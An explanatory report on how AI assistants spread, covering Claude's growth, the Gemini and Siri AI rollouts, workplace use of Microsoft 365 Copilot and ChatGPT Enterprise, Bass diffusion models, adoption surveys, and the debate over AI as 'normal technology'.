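Claude, by contrast, had a competitive model but no consumer platform. Similarweb, which measures online traffic, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, according to The News in Data. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Claude's users said they adopted it mainly because it suited their work, gave good answers and other people recommended it. Only 45 of them answered, but their answers are consistent with Zou's larger survey, in which Claude handled a third of coding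 tasks but was the main assistant of only 7% of users.

Politics also helped Claude grow. In late February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic had declined one, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5, and that people uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in the second week of March. Daniel McCarthy, one of Cohen's coauthors, says in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's total active users stayed about the same while Anthropic's rose sharply. He thinks the publicity brought new people to AI assistants.

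Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May 2026, so its gains outlasted the week of headlines. (Pew's 6% figure comes from just before the boycott and is now out of date.) This growth is a problem for EMARKETER's argument, because if ChatGPT had lost share only because its rivals owned platforms, Claude's share should not have grown over the same period.

### When Google removed Assistant

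Two events this autumn were closer to experiments, because a company changed what many people had on their phones at a known time, for reasons unrelated to how much each person wanted AI. In one, Google replaced Assistant with Gemini on the remaining Android phones.

*Pixel Owners Vent Over Forced Switch From Google Assistant to Gemini* (Kellen, 2026) reports that Google made its last big push in the week of September 28. Some owners again complained about home routines, and also about wrong answers, while others had no trouble. People with complaints are more likely to post, so we can't tell from these posts how many owners were unhappy.

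Kellen says he uses Gemini for little besides reminders, alarms and the occasional recipe. Someone who uses it this way can count as a new Gemini user without doing anything new. A useful study would therefore count people who began asking for things Assistant could not do, and check whether they were still doing so months later. It would also track their use of ChatGPT and other assistants, since some may only have switched from one assistant to another.

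If Google switched phones in a more or less random order, researchers could compare people who lost Assistant in early September with similar people who still had it. Google has the dates and usage records needed for this comparison. But the removals began on September 4 and were largely complete by the end of the month, so the comparison would last only a few weeks. After that, almost everyone who still had Assistant would own a phone too weak to run Gemini, and these people differ from other owners in age, income and much else.

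Many of the people in this last group of switches had kept Assistant for a year or more while Google urged them to move, so they were probably less interested in Gemini than the average Android owner. A small effect on them would not show that the earlier switches also had a small effect.

Google's published totals can't show whether the September removals added Gemini users. Gemini passed a billion users more than three weeks before the removals began, so they did not cause that. In late October Google again said only that Gemini had more than a billion users, which is consistent with a gain of 50 million or no gain at all.

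### Siri AI in some countries but not others

Apple's launch of Siri AI on September 14 allows a better comparison. iPhone owners in the EU and mainland China did not get it, for legal and regulatory reasons, and neither did people with older phones anywhere. Researchers can therefore use both country and phone to compare people who got Siri AI with people who did not.

China is a poor comparison because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their assistants there and people use a different set of products. Ireland and Britain are more promising. Both are English-speaking, but only Ireland is in the EU. The iPhone 15 and iPhone 15 Pro went on sale on the same day in 2023, and only the Pro can run Siri AI. The estimate would be:

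effect = (British Pro change − British iPhone 15 change) − (Irish Pro change − Irish iPhone 15 change)

Each "change" is the rise in the share of owners who use any AI assistant every week. Suppose it is 10 percentage points for British Pro owners and 4 points for British owners of the ordinary iPhone 15. In Ireland, where neither group has Siri AI, the rises are 5 and 4 points. The rise is 6 points larger for Pro owners in Britain and 1 point larger in Ireland, so the estimated effect of Siri AI is 5 points. Subtracting the Irish gap removes the part of the British gap that arises because people who buy expensive phones take up AI faster anyway.

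Researchers should include everyone with an eligible phone, even people who haven't installed iOS 27, because those who update quickly are probably keener on new technology. They also need to measure use across all assistants, since some British owners may only have moved their questions from ChatGPT to Siri. Gemini's user count may leave out people who use Siri AI, even though Siri AI's models build on Gemini.

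Firms such as Sensor Tower can measure whether people open the ChatGPT app less often, but they may have trouble seeing what people ask Siri, which is part of the operating system. Apple can see how people use Siri, but not everything they do in rival apps. A survey of people's country, phone model and weekly use of each assistant could cover both Siri and its rivals, provided it was also run before September or could be compared with a reliable earlier survey. It would need many thousands of respondents to detect an effect of a few percentage points.

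Even the first people to install Siri AI will not have had it for twelve weeks until December 7. We can learn from any results so far how many people tried it, but very little about how many will keep using it.

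## Does AI built into office software get used?

Employers decide whether to provide an AI assistant, and each worker then decides whether to use it, so workplaces are a good place to measure the gap between having access to AI and using it. The best-documented example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office suite. Microsoft has sold it separately from the consumer Copilot that comes with Windows. Employers are buying it fast, but only a small minority of the suite's users have it. In the best study of its early use, most workers who had it did not use it in a typical week.

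### Paid seats, free chat and active use

A paid Copilot seat is a license for one employee. It costs $30 a month before discounts, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Businesses have been able to buy Copilot since November 2023, but Microsoft did not say how many seats it had sold until January 2026.

| Date of announcement | Paid Copilot seats | Share of about 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats |
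|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | Over 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | 6.7% |
| October 2026 | Not disclosed | n/a |

Microsoft (2026) gave the first of these figures and the commercial total on a quarterly investor call. The company took more than two years to sell the first 15 million seats and six months to sell the next 15 million.

The percentages are only a rough guide because the commercial total includes many frontline workers, such as shop or warehouse staff, who may have little use for an assistant that drafts documents. Copilot's share among office workers is probably higher. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, notes that Microsoft disclosed no new Copilot user numbers in October. The figure of 470 million paid seats reported that month in Redmond (2026), *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, covers Microsoft 365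 as a whole.

Some of the growth came from a few very large purchases. By April, Microsoft had sold more than 740,000 Copilot seats to the consulting firm Accenture. In the following quarter, the accounting firm EY gave 400,000 employees a new suite called E7, which bundles Copilot with security software and tools for managing AI agents. Microsoft probably counts E7 seats in its Copilot total, so the total may include seats that employers bought partly for the other software. Paid seats measure how many people have access to Copilot, including some who may never have asked for it.

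Subscribers to the office suite also get a chatbot called Copilot Chat at no extra charge. In January Microsoft said this free version had "multiples more" users than there were paid seats, which implies at least 30 million, but it did not say how often someone had to use it to be counted. Foley notes that the free version had not guaranteed mass adoption of the paid one. She quotes the analyst Greg DeMichillie, who concluded that Office "isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI, since OpenAI had about 35 million paying users without an office suite. Paid Copilot seats have doubled since then, so his conclusion now looks premature. His comparison also mixes consumers who pay for themselves with employers who pay for their staff.

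Microsoft has disclosed much less about active use. In October 2025 it reported more than 150 million monthly users of its Copilots, but that total included products for coding, security, health and consumers. A year later, Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reported that daily users of Copilot had grown more than fivefold in twelve months. Without a starting number, we can't convert that growth into a number of users. Microsoft had also just announced a single Copilot for businesses and consumers, so it isn't clear whose use the figure covers.

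In April Microsoft said that weekly engagement with Copilot had reached the same level as with Outlook, its email program, but it did not define engagement. The measure might be, for example, the average number of days a week that active users open each program, which would leave out everyone who never opens Copilot.

### What workers did when they got Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on Copilot use among 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run from September 2023 to October 2024. Each firm could buy at most 300 licenses at the time, and agreed to allocate at least 50 of them at random among workers it had recruited for the study. About half of the workers got Copilot. Firms did not require anyone to use it for particular tasks, and Microsoft's software recorded what people did for six months.

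The study mainly measured how Copilot changed people's working time, but it also tracked early use. More than 90% of the workers who got Copilot tried it at least once, but only 1.6% used it every week. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% when they first got access, then declined and held steady at around 37% in the last two months of the study.

People used Copilot most in Teams, the program for meetings and chat, where it can summarize a meeting or answer questions about the last ten minutes of one. Outlook came second, where Copilot can summarize long email chains and draft replies. Word came third, partly because many of the workers did not regularly use Word. At firms where few people used Copilot, those who did were more likely to use it for email and less likely to use it in meetings. Dillon and her coauthors suggest that the meeting features may be more useful when several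 colleagues use them together.

Copilot use varied widely between firms, even though all of them had volunteered for the same trial. The average worker used it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in their use, compared with about 12% for their earlier use of email, meetings and Word, and less than 5% for their industry. Every firm had the same product from the same platform owner, so the product alone can't explain the gap. The researchers could not observe training or management, so they can't say what the high-use firms did differently.

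The 37% figure is a poor estimate of use today. Copilot was new, its models were weaker than current ones, and few workers had much experience with AI, all of which probably held use down. On the other hand, the firms may have recruited people who were especially keen to try it. The study also did not track other AI tools. A worker who ignored Copilot may have had ChatGPT open in another window, so these numbers measure the use of one brand, not whether people used AI at work. (Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft.)

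Still, the study helps interpret a more recent claim. In July 2026 Microsoft said customers now reached "high usage" within days of deployment rather than months. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. Suppose everyone at a firm uses Copilot in a random 37% of weeks. The chance that someone goes four weeks without using it is 0.63⁴, or about 16%, so about 84% of the staff would be active in a given month and the firm would qualify. Real use is less evenly spread, so a real firm would need a higher weekly rate. But a firm can qualify even if many of its employees open Copilot only once or twice a month.

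### When an employer orders people to use AI

An employer that has paid for an assistant can tell its staff to use it. A large Chinese medical-device company did so in 2025, and *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the text of every query employees sent. The company had built the assistant on DeepSeek models and adapted it to internal material such as technical documents and customer records. The assistant was not part of an office suite, so the case is evidence about employers telling staff to use AI, not about bundling AI with office software.

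The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees on March 1. By the end of the month, only 14.8% had tried it. On March 31 the chief executive's office ordered all of them to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short would get a warning the first time and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay after that. By the end of April, 46% of employees had tried the assistant, and by the end of June, 59%. The order covered every branch at once, so there is no comparison group, and some people would have tried the assistant in April anyway. But given the slow start, the order probably caused most of April's 31-percentage-point increase. Even so, about four in ten employees had still not sent a single query three months after the order.

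The order did less to increase real use. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% of monthly totals were exactly 200 queries and 95% were 220 or fewer. People put off their queries until the end of the month. About 31% of queries were either unrelated to work or repeats of one the same person had already sent that month.

After complaints that 200 queries was too many, headquarters halved the target in July through an informal memo, which some branches took as an instruction and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and fifteen still required 200 queries in December. Because of these differences, the researchers could compare similar employees who faced different targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per person per month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell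 by about three, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the work-related queries were probably padding too. The researchers classified queries by subject, and someone trying to fill a quota can ask about the company's products as easily as about dinner. Among employees whose totals had clustered around 200, work-related queries also fell when the target did. Abolishing the target and seeing who kept using the assistant would better test whether the mandate created a habit, but the company kept a target in place throughout the study.

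Mandates make vendors' usage figures harder to interpret. If managers at a company start counting employees' Copilot prompts, the company may soon meet Microsoft's definition of high usage, whether or not employees find Copilot helpful.

### Who starts and who continues

ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organizations, did not come with software that employers already had. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied its use with OpenAI's records. All five authors work for OpenAI or were paid contractors. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Adopters had also spent more per employee on research and on overheads such as management and sales. But the largest adopters used ChatGPT less per employee than smaller ones, which suggests that big firms find it easier to sign a contract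 than to spread its use among employees.

The amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among firms that had already adopted ChatGPT by June 2025, so much of the growth happened after the initial purchase. Some of the increase could reflect longer answers or a few heavy users rather than more people using it.

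Six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24% of active ChatGPT users at the average firm, while early-career workers and trainees made up 7%. These shares don't show that managers are more likely to use ChatGPT, because the researchers don't know how many people in each role had access, and job titles were missing for many users. Early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. In a typical week, more than half of all active users got help with documentation or technical writing. Many of them presumably had, or could have had, a word processor with its own AI features, so building AI into the software people write in does not give it a decisive advantage.

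*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) distinguishes more clearly between starting to use a tool and continuing to use it. The study followed the introduction of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that engineers direct by typing commands, among software engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Everyone in this part of the study had access to the tool, so differences in access can't explain who used it.

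Colleagues' behavior was the strongest predictor of whether an engineer tried the tool. Engineers had 216% higher odds of trying it in a given week if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were recent users than if none were. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an increase of this size would turn a 5% chance into about a 14% chance. Engineers whose direct manager used the tool had 82% higher odds of trying it. Murphy-Hill and coauthors acknowledge that some of this may be because similar people work together, and not because they influence one another.

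Engineers counted as having stayed with the tool if they used it on at least five of the first fourteen days, which is a short period for judging a habit. Those who had been submitting the most code before the rollout had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had submitted none. Rank and years at the company did little to predict who stayed. Colleagues still had an influence, but less than they did on first use.

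Engineers who already used the older Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to stay with it. The researchers attribute the lower retention to having a familiar tool to go back to. If that's right, an assistant built into everyday software could slow the spread of a better one, even when both come from the same company.

### Which obstacles can the platform owner remove?

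Price is the easiest obstacle for a platform owner to remove. Microsoft has discounted Copilot, bundled it and given away a chat version. But price mainly affects whether an employer buys seats. The workers in the Copilot experiment and at the Chinese company paid nothing, and many of them still didn't use the tools they had. Price may also start to affect heavier users, because customers will have to decide how much use they are willing to pay for. According to Millward, from December 1 Microsoft is turning on usage-based billing by default for some services under its Copilot licenses for smaller firms. The default spending limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the companies that manage these licenses can set it to zero.

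An office suite should have its greatest advantage in data access. An assistant that can't see a company's files can't answer most questions about its work, and Microsoft already stores many companies' documents, emails and meeting records. Microsoft says Copilot can use all of these without moving them outside the company's security boundary. However, the employer still has to decide who may see what. If a folder of salary records has been left open to all staff by mistake and nobody has noticed for years, an assistant that searches everything a worker is allowed to open could find it in seconds. The platform owner can provide tools to look for such folders, but only the employer knows who should have access, and a cautious employer may hold back the assistant until someone has checked.

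Employees may not use an AI assistant even when it has good access to company data. The Chinese company's assistant was free and had information about the company's products and customers, yet about 85% of employees did not try it in the first month.

Lack of training is a common reason people don't use AI built into office software. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, cites a Danish survey by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in which non-users mentioned a perceived need for training more often than any other barrier. A platform owner can make an assistant easier to use and publish tutorials, but it can't give employees time off to learn. A single introduction may not be enough. Some firms in the Copilot experiment held training sessions at the start, which may have contributed to the early peak in use, but use then fell.

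How well AI fits a task depends partly on the platform owner, who can improve the model and add features, and partly on the job. Henseke analyzed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, of whom 12% used generative AI for their work. People were much more likely to use it if their occupation involved many tasks that AI can help with. This link was stronger for workers who had a university-level education, did more abstract work, or had more say in workplace decisions.

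Researchers disagree about how much managers matter. Henseke reports that a study by Alexander Bick and colleagues found employer encouragement to be the main reason American workers use AI more than Europeans do. In his own results, workers' skills and their influence over how they work matter more. The two explanations are compatible, since a manager can encourage people and also leave them free to experiment. Many workers were bringing their own tools to work at the time of the 2024 survey, so it may understate the importance of employers now that more of them provide an assistant.

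Employers can also forbid a tool or take it away. Shortly after the period that Murphy-Hill and coauthors studied, Microsoft told most of its engineers who used Claude Code, a rival coding agent made by Anthropic, that their licenses would end in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI. A phone owner who dislikes a new default can usually install something else, but these engineers could not keep using Claude Code at work by changing a setting.

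## How should platform distribution enter a forecast of AI diffusion?

To account for platforms, a forecaster has to decide what platforms change. Bresnahan and Yin's work on browsers and Allcott and colleagues' search experiment both measured how people divide their use between brands. Neither measured how much a platform speeds up AI adoption across a whole population. A simple model of diffusion makes it clearer which number is missing and how much the forecast depends on it.

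### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass published a model of how people take up new products such as color television. It divides the reasons for adopting into two. Outside influence, p, covers advertising, news and anything else that reaches people whether or not they know a user. Imitation, q, covers what people pick up from existing users. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then:

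rate of adoption = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

The first bracket is the yearly rate at which the remaining people adopt, and the second is the share of people remaining. At launch F is zero, so only p matters. Imitation takes over as F grows, and adoption slows again when few people are left. *Too Human to Model* (2025) describes how a higher p speeds up early adoption and a higher q makes the later part of the curve steeper.

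Solving the equation gives the time at which half of the eventual adopters have the product:

t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

Suppose q is 0.4 a year. If p is 0.01, the halfway point comes after ln(42)/0.41, or about 9.1 years. If a platform raises p to 0.05, it comes after ln(10)/0.45, or about 5.1 years. (For past products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38.)

The four-year gain is large, but it depends on the platform pushing adoption from the start. The higher p makes the remaining people adopt nearly four times as fast when 1% of eventual users have adopted, but only 16% faster when 60% have, because by then most of the influence comes from other users.

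Many platform launches look more like a single jump in adoption than a permanently higher p. Suppose an update makes 10% of eventual users adopt overnight, with p at 0.01 and q at 0.4. If this happens when the product is new, it puts adoption about 4.2 years ahead of schedule. If half of the eventual users have already adopted, the same jump, from 50% to 60%, moves it ahead by only about one year. So a platform that starts offering an assistant now should speed up adoption less in a country where most people already use one than in a country where few do.

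Forecasters have little evidence for choosing p and q for AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a few quantitative diffusion models specific to AI, including one of AI patents and one of a single financial company. The basic model also assumes that adopters never leave, which is reasonable for color televisions but not for AI assistants, since people can try one and then stop using it.

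### Faster growth, a higher ceiling or a different brand

A platform might raise p, so that the same people adopt sooner. It might raise the ceiling by reaching people who would otherwise never adopt. Or it might only move users from one brand to another. The table shows these possibilities for a hypothetical population in which, without the platform, 60% of people would eventually use an assistant, with p at 0.01 and q at 0.4.

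| What the platform does | Users after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until 30% of people use one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.5% | 35.5% | 59.3% | 9.1 |
| Raises p to 0.05 | 29.1% | 54.5% | 59.9% | 5.1 |
| Raises the ceiling to 80% | 11.3% | 47.3% | 79.1% | 7.9 |
| Moves users between brands | 8.5% | 35.5% | 59.3% | 9.1 |

After five years, the higher p has more than tripled the number of users, while the higher ceiling has made little difference. After twenty years, the higher p has almost no effect, and the higher ceiling has added 20 percentage points. A forecaster should therefore focus most on p for the next two years and on the ceiling for the 2040s.

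Data from the first months after a launch can't distinguish faster adoption from a higher ceiling on adoption, since a burst of new users looks the same whether they would have come later or never. Groups in which adoption had already stopped growing are more informative. If use among people over 65 had been flat for two years and began to rise after a phone update, the update probably raised the ceiling for them.

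In the US, the case for a much higher p is weak, since most non-users already know about chatbots and aren't interested. A default assistant would raise the ceiling if it got some of them to try a chatbot and they changed their minds, but we have the least evidence for this effect.

### From devices to regular users

The Bass model does not convert a platform's size into a number of users. A funnel can do that. It starts with the number of devices and multiplies by the share that passes each step. With invented numbers, and one owner per device:

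2 billion devices × 60% eligible × 50% updated × 30% try it × 40% stay = 72 million regular users

If 50 million of those 72 million regular users already used another assistant every week, the launch added 22 million people to the number who regularly use an assistant, or 1.1% of device owners.

Small errors in a funnel compound because its percentages are multiplied together. If each of the four percentages were a quarter lower, the result would be 23 million regular users, and if each were a quarter higher, it would be 176 million. All four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but publishing the 72 million without a range would overstate how precisely the number is known.

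The steps also depend on one another, since people who update early are probably more likely to try the assistant and keep using it. Suppose that a year later 80% of devices are eligible and 80% of those have the update, for a total of 1.28 billion devices. If people tried the assistant and kept using it at the original rates, there would be 154 million regular users. But if only 20% of the latecomers try it and 30% of those keep using it, there would be 113 million.

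A forecast should take its trial and retention rates from people who got the assistant in a similar way. The best workplace figure, 37% of workers with Copilot using it in a given week, comes from firms that volunteered for a study of software they had paid for. It would be a poor estimate for an assistant that appears on people's phones without their asking for it.

### When people already use the assistant

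Forecasting how fast a better model will reach people who already use an assistant is a separate problem. The provider can change the model on its own servers, so the delay depends on when it decides to release the new model, what that model costs to run, and whether the model is available for the user's device, language and country.

OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, which works through a problem before answering, to paying ChatGPT users on September 12, 2024. From January 31, 2025, free users could use one by pressing a button. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a switcher that turned thinking on automatically for some questions. So free users waited about four and a half months for access to thinking and nearly eleven months before they could get it without asking.

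Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that nearly a year after the first thinking model was released, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. A few days after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that daily use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Curiosity about a new release probably explains some of the increase. But free users had already been able to turn on a thinking model for six months and rarely did, which suggests that having to choose was the main obstacle.

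Siri AI involved other delays. Some users had to wait six weeks for their language, the legal dispute delayed the assistant for iPhone owners in the EU, and people with older iPhones have to wait until they buy a newer one, which could take years. These delays overlap, so someone with an old phone who speaks an unsupported language gets it when the longer of the two waits ends.

Platforms can also move users to a less capable model to cut costs, as Google did when it limited free Gemini accounts to its least capable model. A forecast of how new model versions spread should allow for such reversals.

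Two cases are too few for an average, but they suggest a starting range. If a provider replaces the model behind an assistant for everyone, the delay can be less than a day. If a capability is expensive to run, a reasonable first guess for free users is about four to eleven months, or longer if the capability needs a new device. Falling costs could shorten this delay, and a shortage of computing power could lengthen it.

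### What adoption surveys count

Any forecast of category adoption needs a starting level, and published US figures range from 18% to 62%. The most useful series comes from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) counts any use of generative AI, at work or at home, by adults aged 18 to 64. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) counts only employed people who use it for their jobs. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds the share who used it for their jobs in the past week.

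Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymized records of activity on its platforms instead of asking people, and scales the records up to each country's population aged 15 to 64, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The US figure for the second quarter of 2026 appears in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey to measure use by firms.

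| What the US figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI (Bick and colleagues) | Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% |
| Adults who use chatbots (Pew) | February 2026 | 49% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs (Bick and colleagues) | Second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% |
| Workers who did so in the past week (The FRED Blog) | Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% |
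| People aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, from usage data (凤凰网) | Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% |
| Firms that have adopted AI (Allen) | End of 2025 | 18% |

These figures are compatible because they count different things. A firm can count as a non-adopter while half its staff use ChatGPT, and someone who tried an image generator once may report in a survey that they use generative AI. But if a forecaster started with Microsoft's 33% and checked the forecast against Bick's survey, adoption would appear to nearly double without anyone changing their behavior.

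Microsoft's measure is likely to understate how much platforms contribute to the spread of AI. It covers selected websites and apps but leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026). If a company put an assistant inside a spreadsheet and millions of people began to use it there, the measure could miss all of them.

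It is still useful for comparing countries. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that worldwide use rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of the year. It reached 18.8% in the second, when Thailand was at 13.4%, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). Singapore was at 64.3% and the United Arab Emirates above 70%. Android, Windows and WhatsApp reach people in all of these countries, so AI use can evidently differ enormously between countries that have the same platforms. Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) lists internet access, basic digital skills, electricity and the weaker performance of models outside English among the reasons. Most of these limit how many people can eventually use AI, and a default setting can't change them.

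(Rankings are a bad substitute for adoption rates. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) put the stall in its headline, but only the country's rank stayed the same. Its adoption rate rose by 1.7 points in the quarter.)

Bick's series shows how hard it is to estimate the ceiling. In that series, use rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2.5 points a quarter, with no clear slowdown. Two different curves can pass through both of those figures, ignoring p because it matters little at this stage. The first has a ceiling of 75% and a q of 0.66, and the second has a ceiling of 95% and a q of 0.42. The curves stay within a percentage point of each other over those seven quarters. By mid-2028 the first reaches 71% and the second 77%, and by mid-2030 the gap is about 13 points.

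Such curves can forecast badly when they are fitted too early, as happened with solar power. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to early data on household solar panels and tested it on later quarters. The model's forecasts were off by 47% on average because adoption had not yet begun to follow the S-shape. A model of how households decide whether to buy now or wait was off by 16%. AI adoption in the US is further along than solar adoption was in that data, but a good fit to the past two years is still weak evidence about the ceiling.

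### How much do organizations slow things down?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of rapid diffusion pay too much attention to access. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to use them, and the wider spread of their use. Each has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models need not lead to a sudden change in the economy.

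Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, factories saw few of the expected productivity gains. Owners who just replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little. They had to redesign the factory around the production line, and then change how they hired, trained and supervised people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes, which they think will take decades.

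They also separate safety-critical uses from the rest. They collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions by predicting what individuals will do, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already found the infection.

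For ordinary uses, "AI as Normal Technology" points out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The paper argues that people can get access to a product immediately but need time to learn to use it well. Its follow-up summarizes this as "deployment is not diffusion". The follow-up accepts that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and argues that diffusion feels much faster because people now have to decide about each new capability as soon as they hear of it.

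If this is right, platforms remove an obstacle that was already small. That fits Copilot, which millions of people have but few rely on. But "slightly" is a guess, because the essay doesn't estimate how much access through platforms adds. Its follow-up also cited a slowdown that turned out to be temporary. To show that early growth can be misleading, it noted that ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users and then a year to reach 200 million. ChatGPT now has over a billion.

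Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A central issue for him is whether AI will speed up its own development. They answer that the obstacles to using AI lie mostly outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI improves itself. A later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* by oliviahelens, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for its popularity isn't evidence about how fast AI will spread.

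The two sides also read the same surveys differently. Many doctors say they use AI, which might suggest that even cautious professions are adopting it fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this use includes transcribing dictated notes, and that the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Much of the disagreement is about whether organizations will have to change before future AI is useful to them. An assistant that drafts emails is worth little until workers change their habits. An agent that could do a whole job through ordinary email and files might require far less change, and new companies could organize around such agents from the start. The electricity example is a weaker guide to how these agents would spread. We can't settle the question with data on today's office assistants.

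So far, the data support a middle position. The share of US work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in less than two years, according to the FRED Blog, and workers' estimates of the time saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours. Use is therefore deepening as well as spreading, but from a low level. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes adoption as about as fast as that of personal computers in the 1980s. That is fast for a workplace technology but much slower than the growth of ChatGPT's user count.

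*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick et al., Equitable Growth, 2026) examines AI use by task among nearly 14,000 workers. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using it. AI use in occupations that handle sensitive records is well below what the technology would allow. For example, only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, against a predicted 61%. By contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about double what common measures predict. Rules and employers hold some workers back, while others find uses that nobody planned.

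The same study found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. If experience causes this, a platform that gets people to start sooner could also deepen their use later, an effect the Bass model leaves out. But keen people tend to start early, so some of the difference may have been there from the beginning.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the research on AI at work and found more reorganization in open-source software projects than in traditional companies, where little changed even when individuals became more productive. They also note that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI estimate whether AI could do the tasks, and ignore the costs, laws and habits that affect how soon anyone lets it. A forecaster who treats exposure as adoption will be too early.

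### More code, but fewer new releases

Software is a good place to check whether heavy AI use leads to more output, because developers leave records at each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year were probably using AI privately.

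Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, the sets of changes that developers save as they work, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, finished versions for others to use, rose by 30%.

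Demirer and his coauthors think that human work, such as reviewing code and managing releases, is holding output back. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. That is low. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Increasing A beyond 2.8 therefore adds almost nothing unless people can review code faster or AI also takes over the reviewing.

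The study is observational. A developer might start using an agent just as a busy project begins, which would exaggerate the effect on commits, but adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. It is also unclear whether the numbers apply outside software. The gap between commits and releases is harder to explain away, because both come from the same developers.

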